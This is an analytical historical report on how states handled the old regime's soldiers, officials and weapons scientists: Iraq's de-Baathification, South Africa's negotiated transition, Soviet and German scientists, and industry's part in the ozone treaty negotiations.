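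By then he could not easily undo it. When he left Iraq in June 2004, he revoked the powers he had delegated to the commission, but the interim constitution kept it in existence. The next prime minister, Ayad Allawi, a former Baathist, cut off its funding and withdrew the credentials of three-quarters of its staff. The commission recovered after the election of January 2005, which Sunni parties boycotted and a Shia-Kurdish alliance won. In a leaked cable, the US Embassy in Baghdad (2005) reported that very few people won their appeals, while a source inside the commission said it had granted 17,500 exceptions that year. Unlike a successful appeal, which would have cleared a person's name, an exception was a favour from the people running the purge. In 2010 the body that replaced the commission barred more than 500 candidates from the parliamentary election.

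ICTJ argues that the basic mistake was dismissing people for their rank rather than their behaviour. It advises governments to screen individuals against clear criteria for a limited period, under leaders insulated from electoral politics. Chalabi and Maliki lacked that insulation because both had ambitions in electoral politics.

### The missing pay

Bremer warned Rumsfeld in a memo of 19 May that leaving soldiers without an income risked "serious discontent, increased terrorism, and much higher crime rates". He disliked the idea of paying people who had worked at the heart of the regime, but recommended a single payment equal to a month's salary. He added that the payment would come late because the CPA had no staff lists for the army.

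CPA officials then argued for a month over whether to pay the soldiers and how much. Walter Slocombe, who ran military affairs for Bremer, was among those who at first resisted paying men who had recently been at war with the United States. Former soldiers demonstrated in several cities. In mid-June Bremer wrote to Rumsfeld that these men, with their weapons training and networks, were a significant threat. On 23 June the CPA announced monthly stipends for career soldiers at roughly their old basic pay, but excluded about 6,000 men in the Baath Party's top four ranks. Payments began in July.

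The CPA could perhaps have paid many of them sooner. Colonel Paul Hughes, an American officer who dealt with what remained of the Iraqi army, had been in touch with Iraqi officers who had registered 137,000 former soldiers for a $20 emergency payment. Dobbins notes that using this list might have caused trouble with former soldiers who weren't on it.

The demonstrations stopped as soon as the CPA announced the stipends, and coalition intelligence officers dropped "former officers" from their list of threats. This is the closest thing to a test of what the soldiers wanted, and it suggests that modest sums satisfied many of them. But the insurgency grew for years while the payments continued, so it doesn't show that the money ended their support for violence.

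### Did the orders feed the insurgency?

The argument that disbanding the Iraqi army fed the insurgency is easy to follow. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their income and standing in the same week, and most career soldiers still had their weapons. Insurgent groups were soon offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier and $500 to disable an armoured vehicle. Pfiffner adds that the Americans broke a promise. From 2002 they had dropped leaflets telling Iraqi soldiers not to fight and promising that those who obeyed could serve in the army after Saddam. Most did go home. Bremer's critics also cite an intelligence estimate that most of the army could have been back at work within two weeks.

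Bremer and Slocombe answer that the army had already dissolved itself. On 17 April General John Abizaid, the deputy commander of American forces in the region, reported that no organised Iraqi units remained. Looters had stripped the barracks of wiring, plumbing and bricks. Slocombe thought that conscripts, many of them Shia, would not return unless forced to. The army was also top-heavy. The CPA counted some 11,000 generals, though this apparently included colonels and many officers who had in effect retired.

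The soldiers had already gone home when Bremer issued Order 2, but they still had ranks, salaries and pensions, which the order took away. In its summary of the Dobbins history, RAND concludes that it would have been better to put them on inactive status, keep paying them, and recall individuals and units as needed. That would not have required barracks or a quick decision about who deserved to serve. The CPA instead planned to train 12,000 new soldiers in the first year and to have three divisions a year later. Several American commanders had allowed the order to go ahead because they expected many soldiers to be recalled quickly.

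Keeping an old force without reforming it was no solution either. Bremer had kept the Iraqi police, but RAND points out that they took longer than the new army to become effective and were themselves a source of insecurity for several years.

The purge of civilians was popular at first. In a poll released in August 2003, about 27% of Iraqis wanted all Baathists out of office and another 67% wanted some out. Pollsters may have reached too few Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated the regime. By early December, CPA officials in Anbar, Salah ad Din and Ninewa, provinces with large Sunni populations, had reported growing Sunni hostility to the purge, and the insurgency was strongest in Sunni areas.

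No one has counted how many dismissed soldiers or officials took up arms, so no one can say how much the two orders added to the insurgency. It would almost certainly have happened without them, because the occupying army was too small to stop the looting and the Sunni minority was losing power. But the orders very probably made it larger. The weeks without pay did avoidable harm, and the purge did more lasting damage because politicians could keep using it against rivals.

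The link between Order 2 and Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured Mosul in 2014, depends mostly on the careers of a few men. Samir al-Khlifawi, once a colonel in Saddam's air defence forces, planned the group's expansion into Syria. Fadel al-Hayali, a former lieutenant colonel, became deputy to its leader. Such officers had skills the group needed. But its founder, the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, was already in Iraq before the invasion and would have fought the Americans whatever they did with the army. American troops and Sunni tribesmen had nearly destroyed the group by 2010. It recovered during the Syrian civil war, while Maliki, by then prime minister, was driving Sunni politicians out of public life. Order 2 helps explain why the group had capable commanders, but not why it could capture Mosul eleven years after the order.

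### Slovo's sunset clause

South Africa's white government still had a working army, police force and treasury when it began to negotiate an end to its rule. In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela from prison. By mid-1992 the talks had broken down. De Klerk's National Party wanted a lasting share of power for the white minority, and the ANC wanted majority rule. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and the election of April 1994.

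Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a senior figure in the ANC, proposed a compromise later in 1992 in the party's journal, *The African Communist*. He reminded his colleagues that they had not defeated their enemy. Even if the ANC won an election, it would have to govern through a civil service, army and police force full of the old regime's people, who could bring down a new democracy if they feared for their livelihoods. He suggested that the ANC accept a "sunset clause", meaning compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years. He also suggested offering civil servants and soldiers guarantees about jobs or retirement terms, and amnesty to those who disclosed what they had done. He ruled out a permanent minority veto, or anything else that would stop a later government from undoing racial inequality.

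It was hard to call Slovo soft, because he had been chief of staff of Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the ANC's armed wing, and the security police had killed his wife, Ruth First, with a parcel bomb in 1982. Some colleagues still attacked the proposal. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's national executive, argued that Slovo was mistaking a retreat for a strategy, since the purpose of the struggle had been to dismantle the old state, not share it. The executive adopted the proposal's main ideas that November.

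South Africa's negotiators wrote power-sharing into an interim constitution in 1993. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its strength, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. In April 1994 the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party 82. De Klerk became one of Mandela's two deputies, and his party took six ministries, including finance, while the ANC held defence and the police.

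The arrangement was to last until 1999. But in May 1996 the constitutional assembly adopted a permanent constitution without compulsory power-sharing, and the next day de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the cabinet at the end of June. The party moved into parliamentary opposition, and the army and civil service stayed at work. By then two years had passed without the mass dismissals that many white officials had feared.

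Civil servants kept their jobs and pension rights under South Africa's interim constitution. To stop officials from rewarding one another before the handover, the negotiators also let a commission led by a judge review promotions and pay rises from the last year of white rule. The state had meanwhile begun to put much more money into public servants' pension funds, which added to its debts but protected officials better than a politician's promise to pay them later.

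The amnesty was stricter than many officers had hoped. The interim constitution promised amnesty for political crimes, and Parliament set the terms in 1995. Anyone seeking it had to apply in person to a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and disclose everything relevant about the crime. The committee received about 7,100 applications and granted 849. Many of those it refused came from ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political motive.

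An offer of amnesty attracts only people who think a court might otherwise convict them. In October 1996 a judge acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and other defendants of murder. Few senior army officers applied for amnesty, and prosecutors afterwards brought very few cases against those who had not applied. Police officers, who had seen some of their colleagues convicted, disclosed much more.

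### Making one army out of seven

The security forces posed a real threat. Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the defence force, was organising Afrikaners for armed resistance and claimed tens of thousands of followers, though the serving army did not join him. In March 1994 some of his followers went to prop up the ruler of Bophuthatswana, one of the nominally independent black "homelands" that apartheid had created, but retreated in humiliation. Viljoen then led his followers into the election and won nine seats.

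The negotiators had also tried to build a neutral force quickly, forming a National Peacekeeping Force of about 3,000 men from rival armies and police forces to protect the election. It performed so badly in its first weeks, in the townships east of Johannesburg, that the old army had to take over.

The permanent merger began on election day, 27 April 1994. The new South African National Defence Force combined the old defence force, the armies of four homelands, MK, and the Azanian People's Liberation Army (APLA), the armed wing of a smaller liberation movement. Fighters from the Zulu-based Inkatha party joined later.

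| Force | Approximate strength in 1994 |
|---|---|
| South African Defence Force | 90,000, including civilian staff |
| Four homeland armies | 11,000 |
| MK | 28,000 names on its register |
| APLA | 6,000 names on its register |

Only about half of the guerrillas on the two registers ever joined. Some could not be traced, and others found work elsewhere or took a payment and left. The government was taking in new soldiers while planning to shrink the combined force to about 70,000.

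The old force had the advantage in almost everything. The new army adopted its structures, training and standards. General Georg Meiring, who had commanded the old defence force, stayed on as chief under an ANC defence minister, Joe Modise, who had led MK. A placement board decided the guerrillas' ranks, and they then had to take further training. Most had never commanded a conventional unit, and their time in exile was hard to rank on a scale based on courses and years of service.

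Both sides accepted the British Military Advisory and Training Team, a few dozen British soldiers, as a referee. The team monitored the placement boards, advised on training, and checked that former guerrillas met the same standards as everyone else. British officers had done similar work in Zimbabwe and Namibia. The team had no troops to enforce a ruling, so it was a much weaker guarantor than the outside powers in Walter's study of civil wars. But the boards had to justify their decisions in front of outsiders, and a guerrilla who thought a white officer had cheated him could complain to the British.

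### What South Africa paid

Thousands of MK soldiers walked out of their assembly camp near Pretoria in October 1994 over poor conditions, delays and the way white officers treated them. Mandela ordered them back within a week, and the army discharged about 2,000 who didn't return. Guerrillas who left under the official demobilisation scheme got roughly 12,000 to 42,000 rand each, depending on years of service. Many remained poor, and veterans were still protesting about benefits decades later.

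Relations inside the army stayed bad for years. In 1998 Meiring gave Mandela an intelligence report about a supposed plot by senior black figures to overthrow the government. A judge found the report baseless, and Meiring retired early. Siphiwe Nyanda, a former MK commander, replaced him. In 1999 a black lieutenant who had come from APLA shot dead several white colleagues at a base in Bloemfontein. Merging rival armies has had mixed results elsewhere too. South Africa's merger counts as a success mainly because the army never split or attempted a coup.

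In 1994, white men held nearly all the senior posts in South Africa's civil service. The government could not simply replace them, which kept the transition calm but slowed reform. In 1995 it set a target of filling half of its management posts with black staff within four years. To make room it offered generous severance packages, and tens of thousands of people took them. Those who left included many experienced teachers and managers whom the state had wanted to keep, and departments sometimes paid consultants to do their work.

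Amnesty also meant that families of apartheid's victims could neither sue the perpetrators nor see them prosecuted, and the government was slow to pay the reparations that the truth commission recommended. The commission also passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, who let most of them lapse. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a judicial inquiry into whether earlier governments had blocked those prosecutions.

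### West Germany, where the purge did not last

West Germany fits neither lesson. After 1945 the Allies abolished the German army and purged Nazis. By Dobbins's figures, the purge in the American zone affected 2.5% of the population, about 25 times the share the CPA meant to remove in Iraq, and it barred the most senior Nazis from all work except manual labour. No insurgency followed, but the purge did not last. A law of 1951 gave most dismissed officials a right to return to public service, and in 1957 about three-quarters of the senior staff of the federal justice ministry were former Nazi party members. When West Germany created a new army in 1955, it recruited its officers largely from Hitler's, though a civilian board screened everyone who applied for the rank of colonel or above. Democracy survived both the purge and the officials' return. The Allies had hundreds of thousands of troops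 in the country during the purge, and the economy was growing fast by the time the officials came back. Sissons and Al-Saiedi suggest that denazification partly succeeded, though they note the common criticism that it did not keep former Nazis out of high office.

### A bargain and a conquest

De Klerk still commanded an army when he made his deal with the ANC, so he could ask for guarantees, and his soldiers would obey when he told them to accept the result. Bremer had no such partner in Iraq, because Saddam was in hiding until December 2003, his generals had scattered, and nobody could have signed an agreement on behalf of the officer corps. The Americans could have made generous promises, but only to several hundred thousand individuals, with no one on the Iraqi side to vouch for the promises or hold the Americans to them.

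In South Africa, Mandela and Slovo had the standing to persuade their own movement to accept an unpopular compromise, and they had negotiated for four years before taking office. In Iraq, the Shia and Kurdish leaders who stood to gain power wanted a harsher purge than the American one. Six provincial governors wrote to Bremer in August 2003 asking him to enforce Order 1 more strictly. A milder order would have met resistance from the people whose cooperation he needed most.

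The condition of the state mattered at least as much. South Africa's ministries, courts and banks were open on the day after the election, and the same offices as before paid its soldiers through the transition. In Baghdad, looting and fire had destroyed the buildings of 17 of the 20 ministries the Americans had planned to restart, along with most of their files. The CPA could not have kept the old administration running just by leaving people in their posts, because many of the posts no longer had an office, a budget or a manager. Even after Bremer decided to pay the soldiers, the money took weeks to reach them, because the banks weren't working and officials couldn't easily tell who was eligible.

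## What became of weapons scientists when their states fell

A new government can dismiss its weapons scientists, as Bremer dismissed the Iraqi army, but they still know how to build the weapons and can take that knowledge abroad. The United States hardly faced this problem in 1947, because most of the Manhattan Project's remaining staff went on working for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The problem was more serious in Germany in 1945, Russia in 1991 and South Africa in 1993. The victors of the Second World War recruited or seized German scientists. After the Cold War, Western governments paid Soviet scientists to stay at home and do civilian research. South Africa rehired the former head of its chemical and biological weapons programme, whom the United States and Britain wanted it to watch.

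### Taking Germany's engineers

Operation Paperclip, the American recruitment scheme, and its successors had brought at least 1,600 scientists and dependents to the United States by the early 1970s, according to a federal committee's staff memo in the National Security Archive. Physics Today (2023) describes Paperclip's two aims as "exploitation" and "denial". The military wanted to use the scientists' work and to keep them away from the Soviet Union.

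The Soviet Union relied mainly on force. On one night in October 1946, its troops put German specialists and their families on trains to the east. The target list had 2,200 names, including 1,250 aircraft specialists, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. Only 177 of the people deported were rocket specialists. Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim* reports that the Western powers also detained some specialists to pressure them.

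Managers in the Soviet Union kept the German rocket engineers away from the most secret Soviet work and sent most of them home during the 1950s. The Americans gave theirs careers, and Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 missile, went on to direct work on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Yet the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, on a rocket its own engineers had designed. Those engineers had learned a good deal from captured V-2s and from the Germans, but they didn't need to keep the Germans permanently.

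Concentration camp prisoners had built the V-2 in tunnels near Nordhausen, and thousands of them died. American policy barred "ardent Nazis" from Operation Paperclip. According to *What Was Operation Paperclip*, officials evaded this rule by removing or whitewashing evidence of possible war crimes in the scientists' records. The agency that wanted to recruit the scientists also handled their files, so enforcement depended on the people with the most reason to evade the rule.

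Some recruits' pasts came out anyway. The National Archives' *Interagency Working Group (IWG)* page on the surviving files mentions Walter Schreiber, who had been instrumental in medical experiments on camp prisoners. He fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. Arthur Rudolph, a V-2 engineer who later managed the Saturn V programme, left the United States in 1984, after the Justice Department discovered his part in the persecution of prisoners at Nordhausen. By then he had lived there for almost four decades, and the survivors of Nordhausen had waited about as long for anyone to hold him to account.

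### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. American officials feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Congress had passed the Nunn–Lugar Act in 1991 to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The Defense Department managed most of that work, while the State Department supported the scientists through centres in Moscow and Kyiv (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the larger centre, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which opened in 1994.

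*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how the centres worked. Scientists applied through their institutes. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify that the team's senior members had weapons expertise, which the Americans could not check themselves. The State Department then reviewed the proposal with the Departments of Defense and Energy for scientific merit, conflicts with American policy, and military uses. They rejected a proposed rocket for launching several satellites at once, for example, because it could also have launched several warheads. Senior weapons scientists normally had to make up at least half of a team. Before a March 2001 meeting, the State Department found 92 of 148 proposals acceptable but funded only 31.

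A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4. The centres paid this straight into personal bank accounts after checking each institute's quarterly accounts. Their staff spent a day at the institute at least once during a project, interviewing scientists in private and comparing timesheets with the accounts. Pentagon auditors also checked a sample of projects. GAO reviewed 35 projects and found that the centres followed their own rules, although institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit. Officials in Kyiv could recall no violation worse than a scientist charging for time he spent in hospital.

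But nobody monitored the rest of the scientists' time. GAO's figures for American-funded projects in 2000 show how much time that was.

| Days worked on the project in the year | Senior scientists |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 |
| 51–100 | 1,773 |
| 101–150 | 961 |
| 151–200 | 447 |
| 200 or more | 207 |

Three-quarters of the scientists worked 100 days or fewer, and their agreements allowed them to spend the other days on Russian nuclear weapons. Most kept their old jobs and used the work to supplement their pay. The extra money may have made selling secrets less tempting, but it did not turn them into civilian researchers.

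By the end of 2000 the United States had paid about 9,700 senior scientists through the two centres, and all donors together had paid about 21,000. The centres estimated that the Soviet Union had employed between 30,000 and 75,000 such scientists, so the donors had reached between 28% and 70% of them. Four biological institutes under the Russian defence ministry had never submitted a proposal. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now gives a total of more than 80,000 scientists and $1.6 billion, though this includes its later work outside Russia.

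Other American programmes knew even less about the people they were paying. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, explains in The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) that Russia was reluctant to provide a list of its weapons experts. Some programmes therefore asked scientists to describe their own expertise on a checklist, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, and one counted anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential weapons scientist. Weiner estimates that at least half the money went to people with no relevant skills. The programmes also ignored anyone who had already left an institute. Vyacheslav Danilenko would not have qualified, because he left his Soviet weapons laboratory in 1989. Other sources identify him as the foreign expert whom international inspectors suspected of helping Iran. He denies having helped Iran's nuclear programme.

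### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a survey of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, conducted while Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq. Deborah Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample missed the scientists who worried the US government most.

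The main question was whether respondents would consider going to work in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Ball and Gerber also asked how responsible scientists felt for the uses of their research, whether the state should control weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and how they had adapted to competing for grants. Ball presented the results in a lecture in 2004, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarises. About 21% would consider such a move. The share was 12% among people with Western grants and 25% among everyone else. (Those two figures average out at 18.5%, a little below 21%, so they may come from slightly different groups of respondents.)

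Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Having done weapons-related research made no difference. Most respondents felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their work, and most favoured controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. Sixty-one per cent said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.

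Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap between 12% and 25% is too wide to put down to chance in a sample of this size, but the grants may not have caused all of it, because they were not awarded at random. Scientists who sought Western partners may already have preferred the West, and those who won grants may have had better prospects at home. In the ISTC's case, American reviewers also turned down institutes that worked with Iranians in sensitive fields, which would have left fewer willing emigrants among the recipients even if the grants had changed nobody's mind. Recipients also had a reason to give the answer their donors wanted to hear, and the State Department's ISTC programme had paid for the survey.

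*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a conference paper on the same survey, reports that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. This is good evidence that the Western grants themselves had an effect, because if grant winners were simply more able or more contented, Russian grants should have shown the same pattern. Still, people who applied to the West may have been different to begin with. Comparing the winners with failed applicants would be fairer, but there were only about 72 of those, too few for a precise answer. Some of the effect is probably real, since five times the average wage is a good reason to stay, but the claim that grants halved the risk is harder to believe.

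Being willing to consider a job in Tehran is also very different from selling a weapon design. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Most of those who left no longer received grants, so the grant programmes can't fully explain why so few sold secrets. Still, in its assessment of the ISTC, the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage, and that knowledge could leak through travel or the internet without anyone emigrating. It could also leak through teaching. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

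### Who else the money kept in business

Critics in Congress objected that the grants were keeping Soviet weapons institutes alive. An institute whose best people were partly paid by the United States could spend its own budget on something else, including weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) gives good evidence for part of this complaint from a separate Energy Department programme. Of about 6,450 people paid on 97 projects, more than half claimed no weapons experience, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. Some of the funded institutes also supplied expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department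 Program*.

American officials had been answering this objection since the 1990s. In 1999 Leonard Spector of the Energy Department denied that the programmes subsidised weapons work and said that their managers watched for such conflicts, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Congress then barred the department's programme from paying anyone still developing chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them, but did not extend the ban to people working on nuclear warheads. The ISTC limited its payments for institutes' overheads to 10% of a project's cost, and its American reviewers weighed the risk of keeping a weapons institute open.

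A better reply is that closing the institutes would have scattered their staff. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the biological research centre at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28% of its scientists with doctorates, and that Iran was recruiting aggressively. Foreign inspectors could visit an institute, but they had no way to follow several hundred biologists who had taken jobs elsewhere.

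That argument was strong in 1994 but weak by 2007, when Russia could pay its own scientists. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that paid salaries regularly and attracted other funding. The Energy Department had no such plan and still supported 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department had graduated. The Energy Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but rejected the recommendation to reconsider whether the programme was needed, as Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported.

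### Why Russia left

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC on 11 August 2010 without giving a reason. The Moscow office closed in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. Russian officials had been saying since about 2006 that the centre's work in Russia was finished. They also said that most Soviet-era scientists had died or retired. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that officials resented the centre's tax-free status and feared military and commercial espionage. Schweitzer (2012) reports that they no longer wanted foreign programmes reaching into Russia's security establishment.

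Those complaints were about the conditions that had made the ISTC useful to its donors. Russia had let foreigners question its weapons scientists and inspect their accounts when it couldn't pay the scientists itself. Once it could, it had little reason to continue, and the donors had nothing else to offer.

### Rehiring Wouter Basson

Project Coast was apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, run by an army doctor, Wouter Basson. It began in 1981, operated through front companies, and in practice concentrated on poisons for assassinating the state's enemies, according to *Project Coast*, a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). President de Klerk ordered an end to the programme's lethal work in January 1993 and retired Basson that March. Burgess and Purkitt call this a "soft retirement", which left him in the reserves.

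Transnet, the state transport company, hired him at once. In October 1993 he made the first of five trips to Libya. The Americans and British feared that he was selling secrets there, and on 11 April 1994, about two weeks before the election, their ambassadors told de Klerk to brief their experts, destroy the programme's records and inform Mandela. South Africa gave the briefings but kept the records, which it called a national asset. Officials from the US National Security Council wanted those responsible punished, but the American ambassador, Princeton Lyman, thought it more important to stop the knowledge from spreading, and his view prevailed.

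Basson kept visiting Libya, and the two governments suggested that the South African army take him back. The army rehired him as a surgeon in 1995, according to Crime Library's *Apartheid*, a popular account. Black South Africans had the most reason to object, since their new government was paying a man whose programme had made poisons to kill its supporters. His last known trip to Libya was in October 1995, so the job may have helped end the visits.

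Nobody has established what Libya learned from Basson. Some writers believe that the Libyans invited him to help with their chemical weapons plant at Rabta. General Meiring, by then chief of the defence force, said that Basson had passed on only defensive techniques and other information, always under instructions. Basson's trial began in October 1999. *A Libyan connection* (Burger, 2001) reported that the alleged link between the apartheid government and Libya, one of its arch-enemies, puzzled people more than anything else in the case. The judge acquitted Basson in 2002.

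The job gave the army some control over Basson's movements, but not over the documents he already had. When police arrested him in January 1997, more than a year after the army rehired him, they found trunks full of Project Coast papers that he had copied and hidden instead of destroying. The government's best chance to recover them was in March 1993, when it retired him and trusted him to destroy them himself.

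## Industry and armed forces inside treaties on ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons

Chemical and drug companies sell useful products that can also do great harm, and they expect to stay in business whatever the rules. Governments have negotiated with such companies over three treaties. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), completed in 1992, banned chemical weapons and opened ordinary chemical plants to inspection. Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried and failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

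Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) describes a widespread belief that treaties like these work best when businesses help negotiate and carry them out. But companies may help only when they have a substitute to sell or when the rules hurt their competitors more than themselves.

### DuPont changes sides

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked for a delay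 of two or three years.

American consumer companies stopped using CFCs in sprays, and regulators then restricted them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result, while European producers went on selling. In 1980 DuPont helped set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist wider controls. It also stopped funding its research on substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million, because the substitutes cost more than CFCs and customers had no reason to switch.

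In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found serious ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the limit also made commercial sense. CFCs had become a poor business, and their prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. But nobody would pay that much while cheap CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and a treaty would bind its European rivals too, who suspected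 DuPont of having made a secret breakthrough.

DuPont probably didn't have a CFC substitute ready to sell. In March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company still expected safety tests on its leading substitute to take at least five years. A promising replacement for CFC solvents had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

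That month DuPont changed its position again. Its chairman had recently said that the company did not intend to stop making CFCs. Then an international scientific panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, found that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company announced a complete phase-out within three weeks of the chairman's statement. The panel's findings explain the timing better than money does, since prices had not changed in those three weeks. But DuPont was probably able to move so fast because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it had already restarted its research on substitutes.

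DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies abandoned DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC after finding ways to clean circuit boards with water-based products or to avoid cleaning them. The clearest losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, because they could not make the new chemicals. Developing countries won a fund to help them pay for the change, but richer countries refused to make companies license their technology.

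### Company engineers on the expert panels

In 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC production by the end of the century, but they planned to revise the treaty as knowledge improved. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up panels to advise them and invited industry experts onto the one that assessed technology. The experts were supposed to give their own technical judgement, not their employers' views. They could not set deadlines, but governments usually chose dates close to what the panel considered feasible.

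| Meeting | What the panel had reported | What governments agreed for industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Use of the main CFCs could fall by more than 95% by 2000 | End CFCs by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Almost all CFC use could end between 1995 and 1997 | End CFCs by 1996 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Ending HCFCs by 2015 was feasible but too expensive | End HCFCs by 2020, with ten more years for servicing equipment |

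The Vienna decision concerned HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem, the leading producers, wanted to keep selling them for as long as possible. Greenpeace complained that governments had put industry's needs before the ozone layer. It is hard to tell whether the panel's judgement on costs was biased, because companies held most of the relevant information. Falkner notes that governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes.

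Disagreement between companies gave governments some protection from lobbying. The chemical industry lobbied in London against controls on methyl chloroform, a solvent, but electronics companies were already learning to do without such solvents. The panel reported that 90–95% of solvent use could end by 2000, and governments added the chemical to the treaty. World consumption of CFC-113, the main CFC solvent, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

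Producers and customers who worked closely together could overlook a good alternative. Refrigerator makers waited for the chemical companies to supply a new coolant and rejected hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, which don't harm ozone. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten hydrocarbon refrigerators. By 1996 hydrocarbons had 90% of the German household market. In the United States, safety rules effectively kept them out.

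### Halon for tanks and aircraft

Halons, which are related to CFCs, put out fires and suppress explosions very quickly. Halon 1301 can do this in an enclosed space without suffocating the people inside, so armies put it in tanks, navies in ships and air forces around aircraft engines. It is also much more destructive to ozone than the common CFCs.

Governments could have exempted their armed forces from the Montreal Protocol but did not. They had the easier option of letting armed forces keep the halon they had and buy recycled halon from others. The Protocol allows this because it restricts the production and import of halon and leaves its use to national law.

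At Copenhagen, governments agreed to end halon production in industrialised countries by 1 January 1994, except for essential uses. Under the tests in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993), a government had to show that a use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative existed. It also had to have taken all affordable steps to reduce the use and any leaks, and it could not have new halon if existing stocks were enough.

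For 1994, governments asked for less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301. The committee estimated that the world had about 66,000 tonnes, including halon still in working equipment, and that owners would retire equipment containing 5,400 tonnes that year. It recommended refusing every request, partly because exemptions would discourage countries from organising banks of recycled halon. Governments agreed, and UNEP's *Decision VI/8* (1994) records that they allowed no production for 1995 either. The armed forces of the United States, Britain, Russia and Sweden had not asked for any. They had decided to rely on banks, and NATO had helped its members agree to do so.

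The American military had been slow to prepare. A 1989 Pentagon directive required the services to secure supplies for "mission-critical" uses, but GAO's *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991) found that the Pentagon had not clearly defined these uses or done enough to change military specifications that hindered the use of substitutes. The specifications also affected civilian industry, because the military was the world's largest buyer of electronics and required its suppliers to use CFC solvents.

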